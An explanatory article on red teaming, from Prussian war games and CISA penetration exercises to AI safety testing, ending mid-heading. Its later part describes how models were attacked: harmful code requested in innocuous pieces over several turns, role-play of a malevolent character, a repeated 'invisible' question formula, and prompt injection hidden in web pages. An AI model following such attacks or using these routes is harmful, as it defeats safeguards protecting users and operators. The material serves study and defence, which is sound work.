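# What Red Teaming Means in Penetration Testing, Security Exercises and AI Evaluation

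## Where did the term red teaming come from?

In red teaming, an organisation has people attack, outwit or argue against something it is responsible for, such as a war plan, an airport checkpoint, a computer network or an AI model. These people are the red team. The term comes from the armed forces, where one side in a war game played the enemy. Computer security specialists adopted it later, and AI developers after them.

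The term "red teaming" has spread so far that it can appear in two reports with little else in common. One might describe covert tests like those that Micah Zenko, a security scholar, recounted at a book launch, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*. US government staff tried to smuggle fake guns and explosives through passenger screening at six airports, and succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. The other report might describe tests of a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to what a user types. Its developers will usually have given it guardrails, which are training, filters or rules meant to stop it from producing certain outputs. Testers look for jailbreaks, inputs that get the model to produce those outputs anyway, and list the ones that worked. Both reports can accurately use the term, but hardly any of the method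 for testing airport screeners carries over to testing a language model.

### Playing the enemy

The University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) defines a war game as a simulation without real troops in which the decisions of players on opposing sides shape what happens next. *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"*, by the University of Würzburg's Conflict Simulation Group (2019), describes a Prussian war game in which two teams sit in separate rooms, each with its own map, and write orders to imaginary subordinates. Umpires in another room keep the only map that shows where everything is. They decide what the orders lead to and send back no more than a commander in the field would have learned. Each player therefore has to guess what a hidden human opponent is doing, while that opponent does the same. After Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870, other armies took up the game,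 and by the end of the century nearly every industrialised army used something like it.

A live opponent is useful only if they behave like the real one, and the US Naval War College was slow to arrange that. In *Being "Red"*, a history of the college's games, Rosenberg writes that the games of the 1920s and 1930s set the American fleet, "Blue", against a Japanese fleet, "Orange". Students played both sides, on the assumption that the two navies would fight in much the same way. The games showed that the United States might lose a Pacific war, but Rosenberg connects their neglect of Japanese tactics with the surprises the navy suffered between Pearl Harbor and Guadalcanal.

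Later games tended instead to become personal contests between the officers on the two sides, who cared more about winning than about playing Red as the Soviets would. In April 1976, naval intelligence sent the college a permanent "Opposition Team" to direct the Soviet side or support whoever did. The team at first consisted of two officers, a civilian analyst and a secretary. The change was a move away from mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that an enemy thinks the way you do.

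### Why the team is red

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), a critique of how AI developers use the practice, traces the name to the colours of the Prussian game. According to the paper, the army adopted the game in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy.

The 1812 date is only partly right because it refers to the first of two games. Schuurman (2019), in *A Game of Contexts*, a scholarly history, also says the king sponsored the game's introduction in 1812, while the Würzburg group dates its invention to the early 1820s and the order to buy it for every regiment to 1824. Georg Leopold von Reisswitz created the earlier game, which used a large board with movable squares of terrain. His son's later game replaced the board with a topographical map and added dice. The army did not accept it immediately. In one regiment, enthusiasm for the game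 led to a drunken brawl, and Schuurman finds that its place in the army was secure only from about 1860.

The origin of the colours is less certain. Military History Now's *Kriegsspiel* (2019) confirms that the counters were red and blue, but not that red was the enemy. In an 1873 example by the Prussian officer Jacob Meckel, which Schuurman cites, three red platoons cross open ground towards two blue platoons in a good defensive position, and neither colour is identified as the enemy. A museum blog, Strange Old Things (2014), gives a different origin: blue for friend and red for enemy was a French practice that prevailed among the Allies in 1916, and American forces adopted it when they arrived the next year. That is thin evidence, and it fits badly with a naval college that was calling its chief opponent Orange. The title of Friedman's *Blue versus Purple* (2016), about the college and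 its new enemy, suggests that even the Soviet Union may not have been red there at first. Disruptive Thinkers' *Fighting Like Insurgents* (2011), by an American pilot, reports that in Chinese war games the home side is red and the enemy blue.

The Cold War explanation is simpler. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that ran simulations for the US military, used red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States, as Majumdar and colleagues also report. The common account dates the term to the United States in the early 1960s, so the practice most likely began in Prussia and got its name in the United States. The term was used loosely from early on. One commonly cited example from that decade involved no enemy. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, assembled a red team and a blue team to examine which contractor should get an experimental aircraft.

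### What the attacker knows and may do

A team that plays the attacker looks for vulnerabilities, weaknesses that someone could exploit to cause harm. Which ones it finds depends a good deal on its threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, with what access and resources, and for what purpose. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a survey by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, includes two programmes with very different threat models.

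The Navy's programme began in the early 1970s and looked for ways in which the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines. Its members had access to the details of the submarine force. They worked from what physics and the conditions at sea allowed, so they did not have to think like Soviet officers. The missile defence agency's programme at Kirtland Air Force Base, by contrast, gave its teams no classified information about the American system they were trying to defeat. For each task, about half a dozen young officers and civil servants with recent engineering degrees designed countermeasures. They often built them too, using commercial electronics and standard machine tools, and several of the devices flew in tests. If a team had found no countermeasure, that would have been weak evidence that an enemy with spies and a large research budget would also fail. The Defense Science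 Board could not tell whether the teams' work had changed the missile defence programme.

The blue team defends the organisation under test. The rules of engagement set out in writing what testers may attack, how and when they may attack it, and who must know about the test. Some limits are unavoidable because an exercise shouldn't cause real damage, such as sinking a ship, but limits can also decide the result in advance.

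The standard example is Millennium Challenge 2002, an American experiment with new ways of fighting. Cancian (2017) recalls in *Red Team*, a review of Zenko's book of the same name, that the commander of the opposing force defeated the blue side with simple techniques, sending messages by runner and using suicide boats. The organisers had advertised some free play for that force, but the Defense Science Board concluded that they had orchestrated events in a way that ruled it out, and called the exercise "more demonstration than experiment".

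### Arguing with one's own side

In May 1942 the Japanese Combined Fleet spent four days gaming its plan to attack Midway. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against Japan. Someone asked what the carrier force would do if American carriers appeared on its flank, as they later did at Midway. The answer was vague, and nobody followed it up. The Defense Science Board, which retells the episode as a failure of red teaming, adds that many officers came away dissatisfied with the plan but kept their reservations to themselves. A better imitation of the American navy would have had limited value, because the fleet also needed someone who was free to tell the admiral that the plan was bad.

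In its other old sense, red teaming means giving people licence to challenge an organisation's own plans and assumptions in an organised way, with or without a simulated enemy. The more precise name for this is alternative analysis. The publisher's description of Zenko's *Red Team* (2015) traces the idea, though not the term, to the Devil's Advocate, the Vatican official whose job was to discredit candidates for sainthood.

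A more popular story credits Israel with a "tenth man", who has to disagree whenever nine colleagues agree. Majumdar and colleagues write that Israeli intelligence did create a unit, Ipcha Mistabra, to challenge prevailing assumptions after the surprise of the 1973 Yom Kippur War. They trace the version most people know to the film *World War Z*, whose writers embellished that practice.

Both senses took institutional form in the United States in 1976, when the Navy was installing its Soviet players and a "Team B" was reassessing the official intelligence estimates of Soviet strength. Rosenberg treats the two as products of the same worry about Soviet power. Their work had little in common, since the Navy's players had to be faithful to Soviet doctrine while Team B had to reach its own view of what the Soviets had. Team B's independence did not make its assessment sound, and Begley calls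 it "corrupted" in *Red Team*, another review of Zenko's book. In the Board's opinion, a better example was the committee on ballistic missile threats that Donald Rumsfeld chaired in 1998. It looked at the same data as the intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions about how an adversary might acquire missiles.

The Defense Science Board used the term "red team" for groups that stand in for an adversary (including those that attack computer systems), groups that act as devil's advocate, and advisory boards that offer independent judgement. It said that an enterprise sets up all of these to challenge itself, and conceded that the boundary between red teams and other management tools "is not a sharp one". Zenko's definition is about as broad and covers simulations, vulnerability probes and alternative analysis.

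Writers define red teaming differently, which Cancian, a former Marine officer, calls "a small problem of definitions". In the more common usage, red teaming is the part of alternative analysis that looks at a problem from the adversary's point of view. Zenko instead treats alternative analysis as a part of red teaming. A budget review by a team of sceptics would therefore count as red teaming under Zenko's definition but not under the more common one.

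The wide definition has a practical advantage. The Board found that different kinds of red teams fail in the same ways, either because the bureaucracy captures them or because they are so far from the people making decisions that nobody listens. Advice on avoiding these failures applies to both a mock enemy and a devil's advocate. The drawback is that readers can no longer tell from the term whether a red team carried out an attack.

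### After 2001 and Iraq

In 1999 the Army set up an organisation to describe future enemies for its war games and experiments, and the Defense Adaptive Red Team, which served the whole Department of Defense, dates from June 2001. Both predate the attacks of September 11, 2001, which the usual account treats as the reason the department established formal red-team units. Majumdar and colleagues give that account, in which the attacks exposed a failure of intelligence, the department responded by establishing the units, and the CIA created its Red Cell.

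The Federal Aviation Administration had a red team well before either. Zenko told the Council on Foreign Relations that the team grew out of the Lockerbie bombing, and that by the mid-1990s its members were smuggling test items past airport security almost everywhere they tried. They reported this to their superiors. The agency could impose small fines on airlines, but arbitration then cut the fines to almost nothing. After the September 11 attacks, the team's leader, Bogdan Dzakovic, became a whistleblower. Zenko adds that acting on the findings might not have prevented the attacks.

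The events of 2001 expanded an existing practice, but the war in Iraq did more to change what the term meant, at least in the Army. In 2003 the Defense Science Board urged military colleges to teach red teaming as a subject, and the Army soon had a school for it at Fort Leavenworth, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS). The school's *Red Team Handbook* dates it to 2005, while the U.S. Army (2014) dates it to 2006. *UFMCS Red teaming Update* (2019), an official information sheet, attributes the proposal to a task force on intelligence under the Army's Chief of Staff. Officers who had planned the ground campaign in Iraq explained the motive to Zenko: they had been on "mission lock", had not tested their assumptions about what would follow Saddam Hussein's fall, and had dismissed anyone who brought bad news.

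Given that origin, the school had reason to worry about its own side's thinking at least as much as the enemy's. Its handbook defines red teaming as "a flexible cognitive approach to thinking and planning", and the first of its four principles is self-awareness. The exercises include devil's advocacy, comparison of a Team A with a Team B, and the premortem, in which planners imagine that their plan has already failed and work out why. Zenko, who took the two-week course, remembered officers reading social theory and visiting an art museum to think about Mark Rothko's paintings. Officers trained at Fort Leavenworth and testers who carry fake bombs in suitcases are both called red teamers, but each would need retraining to do the other's job.

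The Army later closed the school, which a former Special Forces commander told the magazine Coffee or Die was "shortsighted". Some still argue for bringing its methods back. Oren complained in *Maximize Your Returns* (August 2026) that the Army underuses red teams below the level of generals' headquarters, and called for them in divisions, brigades and battalions. Majumdar and colleagues would like AI developers to adopt this reflective sense of the term as well. Computer security, the field those developers could most easily borrow from, has used the adversarial sense since the 1980s, when the National Security Agency began sending teams to play the attacker against classified systems.

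## How does a penetration test differ from a red-team exercise?

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to find and exploit vulnerabilities in a defined system within agreed limits. A red-team exercise is an authorised simulated attack on an organisation that also tests whether its people and processes detect and stop the attack. The same specialists often do both, with much the same tools. But clients order a penetration test to find out what is wrong with a system, and a red-team exercise to find out whether an intruder could reach something valuable before anyone noticed.

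By the 1970s, American military and computer specialists were using the older term "tiger team" for a group that tried to break into a system with its owner's consent. The term did not distinguish penetration tests from red-team exercises. Penetration testing later became a routine step in certifying secure products. The Naval Research Laboratory's *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems* (1995) covers it in the last of ten chapters, after one on testing a system's security features.

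Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise run by the US Department of Defense, had a far wider target. Over five days in June 1997, a team from the National Security Agency played hostile states and attacked government networks without inside information, using techniques and software that anyone could find on the internet. The team gained full administrative control in more than 36 networks and sent forged emails. It also disrupted communications between military commands, so the exercise tested how the armed forces worked under attack as well as how secure their computers were. A later phase included a mock hijacking of a ship.

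### The steps of a penetration test

If a hospital wants to test the website where patients book appointments, it and the testers first agree on the scope: which machines the testers may attack, which are off limits, on what dates, and whom to call if something breaks. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has all parties agree on these rules of engagement before testing starts. The owner must also give written permission, because the same acts would usually be a crime without it. Rolling Thunder Security, summarising an older NIST guide to testing, treats planning as the most important phase because mistakes in it carry over into all the others. If the hospital leaves its database server out of the scope, for example, the report won't cover that server, however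 weak it is.

The testers then do reconnaissance, collecting what they can about the target from public sources and by contacting the system itself. They don't always have to work like outsiders. The standard method that NIST describes starts from full knowledge of the system, so the testers can spend their paid time looking for flaws instead of rediscovering what the client could have told them.

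The testers then scan the system with software that sends requests to each address in the scope, records which services answer and which versions they run, and compares the results with lists of known vulnerabilities. Some matches will be wrong. A supplier may have fixed a program without changing its version number, or another safeguard may block the attack.

Exploitation shows which suspected vulnerabilities are real. In early 2023 a team from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, probed the public servers of a large federal organisation and found that one lacked the patch for a known flaw in an Oracle product, which a scan could also have found. The team then used the flaw to run its own program on a server behind the website, which proved that an outsider could get in. Although this happened in a red-team exercise, a penetration tester would have taken the same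 two steps. NIST stresses that penetration testing goes beyond automated scanning and needs people with demonstrable skill, so a supplier who only runs a scanner and hands over its output has not done a penetration test in NIST's sense.

The testers' report lists the vulnerabilities they found, with the evidence for each, an estimate of how serious it is and a suggested repair. Once the hospital has made the repairs, the testers try the same attacks again. This retest is easy to leave out of a contract, but without it a reported vulnerability can remain unrepaired. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, an account of an attack on a critical infrastructure organisation, describes an old, unpatched service that the organisation's own security staff had already reported but nobody had fixed.

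The CISA team found a web shell, a small program that lets a remote user run commands, on the same organisation's web server. The organisation's defenders did not know it was there, and its managers thought it was probably left over from a programme that invited outsiders to report vulnerabilities. If so, earlier security testing had made the organisation easier to attack, which is a good reason to have testers remove their tools and confirm the removal in writing.

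### The steps of a red-team exercise

A bank's red-team exercise starts with threat-intelligence specialists studying who attacks similar banks and how. They turn what they learn into scenarios for the exercise. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a guide to such exercises, calls for intelligence about the bank as well as its attackers, because an intruder would also look up the bank's staff, suppliers and leaked passwords.

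Each scenario needs an objective, often called a flag, such as gaining the ability to release a payment or read a particular set of records. A small control team inside the bank agrees the objectives with the attackers, manages the risks and can halt the exercise. The blue team is not told that the exercise is taking place.

Red-team attackers may use any route that the rules of engagement permit, including deceiving staff. NIST lists email, telephone calls, personal conversations and looking over someone's shoulder. The ECB adds sending people into the building under a false identity, and recommends that organisations get legal advice on what is allowed. A penetration test of a website would normally exclude all of these methods because they don't test the site itself.

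An intruder rarely finds what they want on the first computer they control, so they search it for passwords and permissions that let them reach other computers, then repeat the process. Specialists call this lateral movement. Guidance on test plans in the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) divides an attack into getting in, moving through the systems to the objective, and getting out. Every step gives the blue team another chance to notice the intruder.

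Testers who get stuck may receive a "leg-up", such as a login or access to an internal network. A real attacker might spend a year on an obstacle, but the testers have to move on to try the later parts of the scenario. A leg-up affects how the result should be read, because it means the bank had resisted the testers at that point.

If the blue team notices something, its response becomes part of the test. It may isolate a computer, cancel passwords or look for other traces of the intruder. The control team lets the response continue as long as it is safe, but steps in before staff do something drastic because of a simulated attack.

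Afterwards, the two sides compare their records and replay the attack. The testers explain what they did at each point, and the defenders explain what they saw and how they reacted. This joint work is called purple teaming, from the mixture of red and blue. Under the purple-teaming guidance in the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025), the two sides may also discuss other steps the testers could have taken and how the defenders might have responded.

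### An attack on an infrastructure operator

In 2022 CISA spent three months attacking a large critical infrastructure operator at its request. A few trusted members of the operator's staff set the objective, which was to get into two specialised servers that ran sensitive business systems.

The team searched more than three million internet addresses for a way in and found no service that was easy to exploit. A penetration test limited to those addresses might well have ended with a nearly clean report. The red team instead sent tailored emails to seven employees, built a rapport with some of them and invited them to an online meeting. The invitation led to a page with a button that downloaded the team's software. Two of the seven ran it, which gave the team access to one computer at each of two sites.

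From there the team copied data from Active Directory, the Microsoft system in which the organisation recorded its users, computers and permissions. They found that several ordinary users had administrator rights on a document server, and tricked one of them with a second round of emails. The server was unsafely set to keep the login tickets of users who connected to it. The team made the domain controller, which checks the network's logins, connect to the document server, and stole the controller's ticket. They used this ticket to obtain the secret that the network used to sign its login tickets. The organisation had not changed the password behind that secret for more than ten years. The team could now forge tickets for other people and move between sites under their names.

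They eventually gained full control of three workstations connected to the sensitive systems, but they did not get into either server. One server required a second proof of identity in addition to the password, which blocked them. They had a plan for reaching the other, which CISA considered viable, but this part of the exercise ended before they could carry it out.

In the next part the team stopped hiding and carried out 13 actions meant to provoke a response. Nobody reacted when the team sent a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network, locked several administrators out of their accounts, or created a new account with the highest privileges. CISA's list of the 13 actions does include three reactions. Someone or something stopped an attempt to copy the whole directory, and the computer involved was sent for forensic examination. Antivirus software removed a well-known malicious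 file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack. CISA was therefore slightly too harsh when it wrote in its summary that the organisation "did not detect the red team's activity throughout the assessment".

The organisation already ran regular penetration tests and adversarial assessments and spent money fixing what they revealed, which probably helps explain why the team found so little to attack from outside. The passwords of its service accounts, which programs use to log in, were also strong. The team obtained scrambled copies of the passwords for 610 of these accounts and could not crack any. Even so, an intruder could stay in the network for weeks without the security staff noticing.

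### Comparing the results

The table compares the two in their usual forms.

| | Penetration test | Red-team exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A defined system or group of systems | An organisation, including its staff and procedures |
| Coverage | As many vulnerabilities as possible within the scope | A few routes, followed as far as the objective |
| Who knows | Usually the people who run the system | A small control team, but not the blue team |
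| Duration | Usually days or a few weeks | Usually months |
| Measure of success | Vulnerabilities found and proved | Whether the attackers reached the objective, and how soon the blue team detected them |
| Clean result | The testers found nothing exploitable in the scope in the time they had | The attackers did not reach the objective by the routes they tried |

A red-team report is a poor list of what needs fixing. Once the attackers have found one way in, they have no reason to try others, and doing so would increase the risk of discovery. According to the IT Law Wiki, covert tests in general examine how much damage an adversary could do and do not identify every vulnerability. A server may be missing from the report only because the attackers had no use for it.

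A penetration test can be secret without becoming a red-team exercise. A company can have testers attack its website without telling the IT department and still ask only for a list of flaws. But an exercise meant to measure detection loses much of its value if the defenders get a warning, as happened in the exercise with the forgotten web shell. The CISA team used the shell to get in and reported it at once, since a real attacker could have used it too. The defenders began to search their network, and over several weeks they removed the team from all but four machines. Eventually the team and its contacts in the organisation agreed that the defenders would stand down and only report what they saw. The defenders' early success is little evidence of whether they would have noticed the attack without the warning. The team's progress after the defenders stood down shows where an unopposed intruder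 could have gone.

The two measures of a red-team exercise, whether the attackers reach their objective and how long they take to be detected, can also conflict. In the 2022 exercise, the attackers missed their objective, but most of their activity went unnoticed. Time to detection is the more useful measure in that case, provided that the report makes clear what counts as detection. In the 2023 exercise at the federal organisation, CISA waited five months before telling the security operations centre, which had not reported any of the team's activity. The organisation's security software had caught several of the team's tools, including the emailed program that gave the team its first access, but staff did not always read the alerts. System administrators had also spent weeks investigating strange behaviour on some machines without telling the security centre. A penetration test would probably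 not have uncovered either problem, because both lay in how people worked together.

A clean result is weak evidence of security in both cases, for different reasons. NIST describes a penetration test as a measure of resistance within set limits on time, resources and skills, so two testers working for a week can miss a flaw that more people or more time would have uncovered. A clean report also doesn't show whether anyone was monitoring for attacks. When a red team falls short of its goal, the result is hard to interpret without knowing whether a sound technical barrier, an alert blue team or the end of the contract stopped it. In 2022, a technical barrier protected one server, while the other survived partly because time ran out.

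### Copying a known attacker

Adversary emulation means copying the known methods of a particular real attacker. Like the old naval war games, it aims to make the opponent fight as the real one would. The usual reference is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. ATT&CK groups techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as getting in or moving between machines, and gives each one a number. An email with a malicious link is T1566.002, for example, and forging login tickets, as the team did in 2022, is T1558.001. To emulate a particular group, testers look up the techniques that others have seen it use and carry them out in a plausible order.

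The numbers let other organisations repeat parts of an exercise. CISA labelled the steps of its 2022 attack with them and advised other organisations to pick a technique from the list, test their defences against it, adjust those defences and move on to the next technique. This costs much less than a full exercise, but it does not test whether the blue team can recognise an unfamiliar attack without being told what to look for.

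The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that works with ATT&CK, has linked ATT&CK to NIST's catalogue. *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, a page from the group, lists more than sixty techniques and variants that penetration testing is supposed to protect against, from stolen logins to corrupted firmware. The list does not include phishing, which was the way into the network in 2022. Even for the listed techniques, a test protects a system only if it tries the technique and somebody then fixes the weakness.

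Past attacks are also an imperfect guide to the next one. CISA called the covert part of its 2023 exercise "adversary emulation", although it imitated a sophisticated state attacker in general and later a wider range of less skilled ones. The defenders were used to catching their own internal red teams, and CISA found that a new attacker with different habits got past nearly all their detection rules. When the defenders found one of the CISA team's tools, they wrote a rule that uncovered several similar programs but missed the six other systems the team was using to control infected machines. CISA advised watching for what every intruder has to do, such as stealing logins and creating ways to return, instead of for the marks of particular tools.

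### The official American definitions

NIST's glossary defines a red team as an organised group with permission to imitate the ways a possible adversary could attack or exploit an enterprise's defences. The definition comes from a 2022 glossary for US national security systems. The team aims to improve security by showing the effects of successful attacks and "what works for the defenders", the blue team, in an operational environment. Unlike Zenko's definition, this one doesn't include alternative analysis.

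NIST's glossary has a separate entry for the activity, *red team exercise*. It describes "a simulated adversarial attempt to compromise organizational missions or business processes" that reflects real-world conditions. The exercise is meant to comprehensively assess how well the organisation and its systems can protect themselves. The entry does not require the exercise to produce a list of vulnerabilities.

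The official terms are less clear in NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of controls that US federal agencies use to choose safeguards for their systems, because it places red-team exercises under penetration testing. Its control CA-8, "Penetration Testing", has an organisation test systems of its choice, as often as it decides, "to identify vulnerabilities that could be exploited by adversaries". CA-8 has three enhancements, which are numbered additions for organisations that need more than the basic control. One requires independent testers, one adds attempts to get past a building's physical entrances, and one, CA-8(2), adds red-team exercises.

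According to NIST, red-team exercises "extend the objectives of penetration testing" by also examining whether an organisation can defend itself. Penetration testing may take place mainly in a laboratory, while a red-team exercise can reflect real conditions. But NIST also writes that penetration testing "attempts to duplicate the actions of adversaries", which could describe a red team too. CA-8(2) leaves each organisation to define the exercises it will hold, so two organisations that both meet it may have done quite different things.

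The practical argument for this arrangement is that the skills overlap, and that an organisation that has never had a penetration test would learn little from paying a red team to exploit an obvious weakness. But a reader who sees only the heading may mistake a red-team exercise for a longer penetration test.

The two overlap further in FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for the US government. Its requirements for the most sensitive systems include the red-team control, CA-8(2). ATO Pathways, a site that reproduces these requirements, includes NIST's explanation of how a red-team exercise goes beyond a penetration test. But FedRAMP refers cloud companies to its penetration-test guidance for help meeting the red-team control, so a company could easily conclude that a single test will satisfy both requirements.

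The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit organisation that publishes a widely used list of safeguards, also put penetration tests and red-team exercises under one heading in version 7.1 of its list. But it described a penetration test as demonstrating what an attacker could do with a vulnerability, and a red-team exercise as examining the full range of an organisation's policies, processes and defences. Under CIS recommendation 20.3, the purpose of exercises is to test whether an organisation is ready to identify and stop attacks. One accompanying measure is a yes-or-no check that the written policy specifies how often exercises take place, which an organisation could pass even if its blue team had missed every attack.

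### Threat-led penetration testing in the EU

The European Union requires many of its most important financial institutions to undergo red-team exercises, which it calls penetration tests. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on how financial firms should withstand failures of their computer systems and attacks on them, obliges selected firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. They apply by default to the largest banks, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, central institutions such as securities depositories, and some insurers and trading venues. An authority can exempt a firm if the firm's importance or risks do not justify the test.

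These rules are based on TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), a framework that national authorities can adopt voluntarily and that isn't limited to finance. The Commission's regulation copies its method and structure, and the ECB has since adjusted the framework to fit the regulation. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the ECB's changes made purple teaming compulsory and renamed the "White Team" the "Control Team". A bank can therefore meet a legal duty to undergo penetration testing by doing what the ECB calls red teaming.

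A test starts when the authority notifies the firm, which then has six months to submit a detailed scope. An outside threat intelligence provider, whose work typically takes about four weeks, proposes scenarios. The firm chooses at least three, and no more than one of them may depart from known threats. The testers attack the firm's live systems, with a real risk of crashes or lost data. The authority's test managers follow the attack throughout, and the testers report to them and to the control team at least once a week.

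The European Commission set the minimum length of the attack phase at 12 weeks, based on experience with TIBER-EU. The attack is covert, and the parties use a code name for it where they can. The regulation defines the blue team as staff who do not know about the test, on the reasoning that people who expect an attack are more alert than usual. The control team may have attackers and defenders work together for a while, but only if the test cannot otherwise continue and the authority approves. That time counts towards the minimum, so a bank's defenders may have known about a 12-week test for part of its length.

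When the attack phase ends, the control team tells the blue team about the test. The testers have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the blue team must deliver its own report, and the two sides must replay the attack and hold a purple-teaming exercise. The firm later sends the authority a summary and a plan for fixing each shortcoming, with an analysis of its cause. These tests are expensive, and the ECB regards one every three years as the norm.

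The ECB also says that a TIBER-EU test has no pass or fail. Under DORA, the authority issues an attestation at the end, which confirms that the firm carried out the test according to the rules. A bank can receive one even if the attackers reached every flag.

Despite its title, the regulation distinguishes penetration tests from red-team tests. The European Commission explains that conventional penetration tests give a useful assessment of technical weaknesses, often in a single system, but do not cover a targeted attack on a whole firm, including its people and processes. It tells firms to check that the testers they hire can do red-team tests "and not only penetration tests". An outside team normally needs a manager with at least five years' experience of both and at least two other members with two years' experience of each. A bank that hired penetration testers with no red-team experience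 would ordinarily breach the rules.

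## What happens when a model is red-teamed for harmful behaviour?

Safety red teaming means probing an AI model for harmful outputs or behaviour. The attack may be no more than typing a question, and much of the work is deciding what counts as harm and judging text against that decision. Testers who get a chatbot to tell a cruel joke, for example, may disagree about whether they have found anything wrong, whereas in a bank's red-team exercise it is usually clear whether the attackers reached the flag, or target, they were aiming for.

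### From a list of harms to a second test

A developer that wants to know whether its new model would help people break into computers starts by listing the harms it is worried about. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe the list that their company, Scale AI, uses when it red-teams models for clients. The list covers eight kinds of attacker capability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate.

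The developer also needs a written rule for what counts as a violation. The rule can't depend only on a reply's topic, because a model that explains how ransomware locks a victim's files has done much less harm than one that writes the program. Oathout and colleagues want the rule settled before testing starts, because without it two reviewers can disagree about whether the same conversation shows a problem.

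Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises and found three kinds of red team: subject experts, crowds (online workers or visitors to a live event), and other language models. The choice of team affects what a test finds. Crowds with little time tended to go for harms that were easy to produce, so more complex attacks could go untried. Experts went into more depth, but mostly on risks that they or the developer already had in mind. A language model used as an attacker depends on a scoring program, which may recognise only certain kinds of harm.

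In a single-turn test, the tester sends one message and the model replies once. In a multi-turn test, the conversation continues, and the tester can ask for a forbidden program in pieces that each look harmless. Scale scores the whole conversation, so three partial answers that together form a working program count as providing that program. The scorer may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model.

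After scoring, the developer can use the successful attacks as training examples, add a filter that checks messages, or restrict certain accounts. It then tests the model again. OpenAI retried jailbreaks from earlier rounds on GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, and ran new attacks with its own attacker models. The old jailbreaks alone could not have shown whether Astra had become more robust or had only learned to recognise those jailbreaks.

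### Using one model to attack another

Before 2022, developers relied mainly on people to write hostile questions for chatbots. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write them instead. They tested a chatbot version of Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave Gopher the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and had it continue until they had half a million different questions. The chatbot answered them all. A smaller version of Gopher, which the researchers had trained to recognise offensive language, marked 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive.

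The researchers then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive answers. One version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" Most of its questions exploited the same weakness, so its success rate shows how serious that weakness was but very little about how many others the chatbot had. The original half-million questions succeeded less often but were more varied.

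Perez and colleagues cautioned that if no question draws a harmful answer, that is evidence of low risk only for the kind of question they tried. An oversensitive classifier creates false alarms, which people can check, but if the classifier misses a kind of harm, the results won't show that harm. They presented the method as a complement to manual testing. *What is Red Teaming?*, a 2023 overview from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, misreports their result as about 500,000 questions that drew offensive answers. More than 96% of those questions did not.

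Automated attackers have since become much stronger. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI model that learns to attack several other models while they learn to resist it. The attacker can test a draft attack on a defender and revise it based on the result. It is no longer rewarded for a trick once the defenders can withstand it, so a single formula like the "invisible" question should not keep working for long. Under the system's rules of engagement, the attacker may typically change one search result or a few unimportant files, and automatic checks reject attacks that a realistic adversary could not carry out.

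In scenarios from a 2025 competition, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human red-teamers had. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. Most of this work concerns prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a web page or file against the wishes of its user or operator. Testing for prompt injection is part of AI security red teaming, but Wallace and colleagues also studied jailbreaks on subjects such as self-harm and biological weapons, and the same kind of attacker can look for both.

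### Crowdworkers and 38,961 attacks

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran the best-known early test with human testers. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 American crowdworkers talked to an AI assistant about topics they chose and tried to make it say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At each turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to get a harmful reply, and gave Anthropic a large collection of paired replies with a human judgement on each pair.

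The researchers used those pairs to train a model that rated how harmless a reply was, then used it to make the assistant safer. They compared four types of assistant at three sizes. The hardest type to attack produced 16 replies each time and showed the worker only the two with the best scores. The researchers thought it was harmless largely because it was evasive.

The researchers trained another type of assistant to earn high scores from the scoring model. Larger versions of this assistant were harder to attack according to the scoring model, but the workers' ratings showed no clear effect of size. The model's scores are weaker evidence here because the assistant was trained to raise them.

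Ganguli and colleagues let the workers who attacked the model decide what counted as "harmful", and the workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. Three reviewers then rated each conversation in a sample of 1,000. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kappa between the attackers and the reviewers was 0.32 on a five-point scale, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. With agreement that low, other workers could have reported a quite different success rate for the same conversations.

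The size of the collection is also a poor guide to its coverage. About 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Workers were paid per set of conversations, which rewarded speed, and some used a template, such as asking for an insulting term for one group after another. Nobody asked for harmful computer code, although the models' training data included code. Anthropic's own staff found a type of attack missing from the collection when they asked the assistant to play a malevolent character and it did so.

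### Experts and GPT-4

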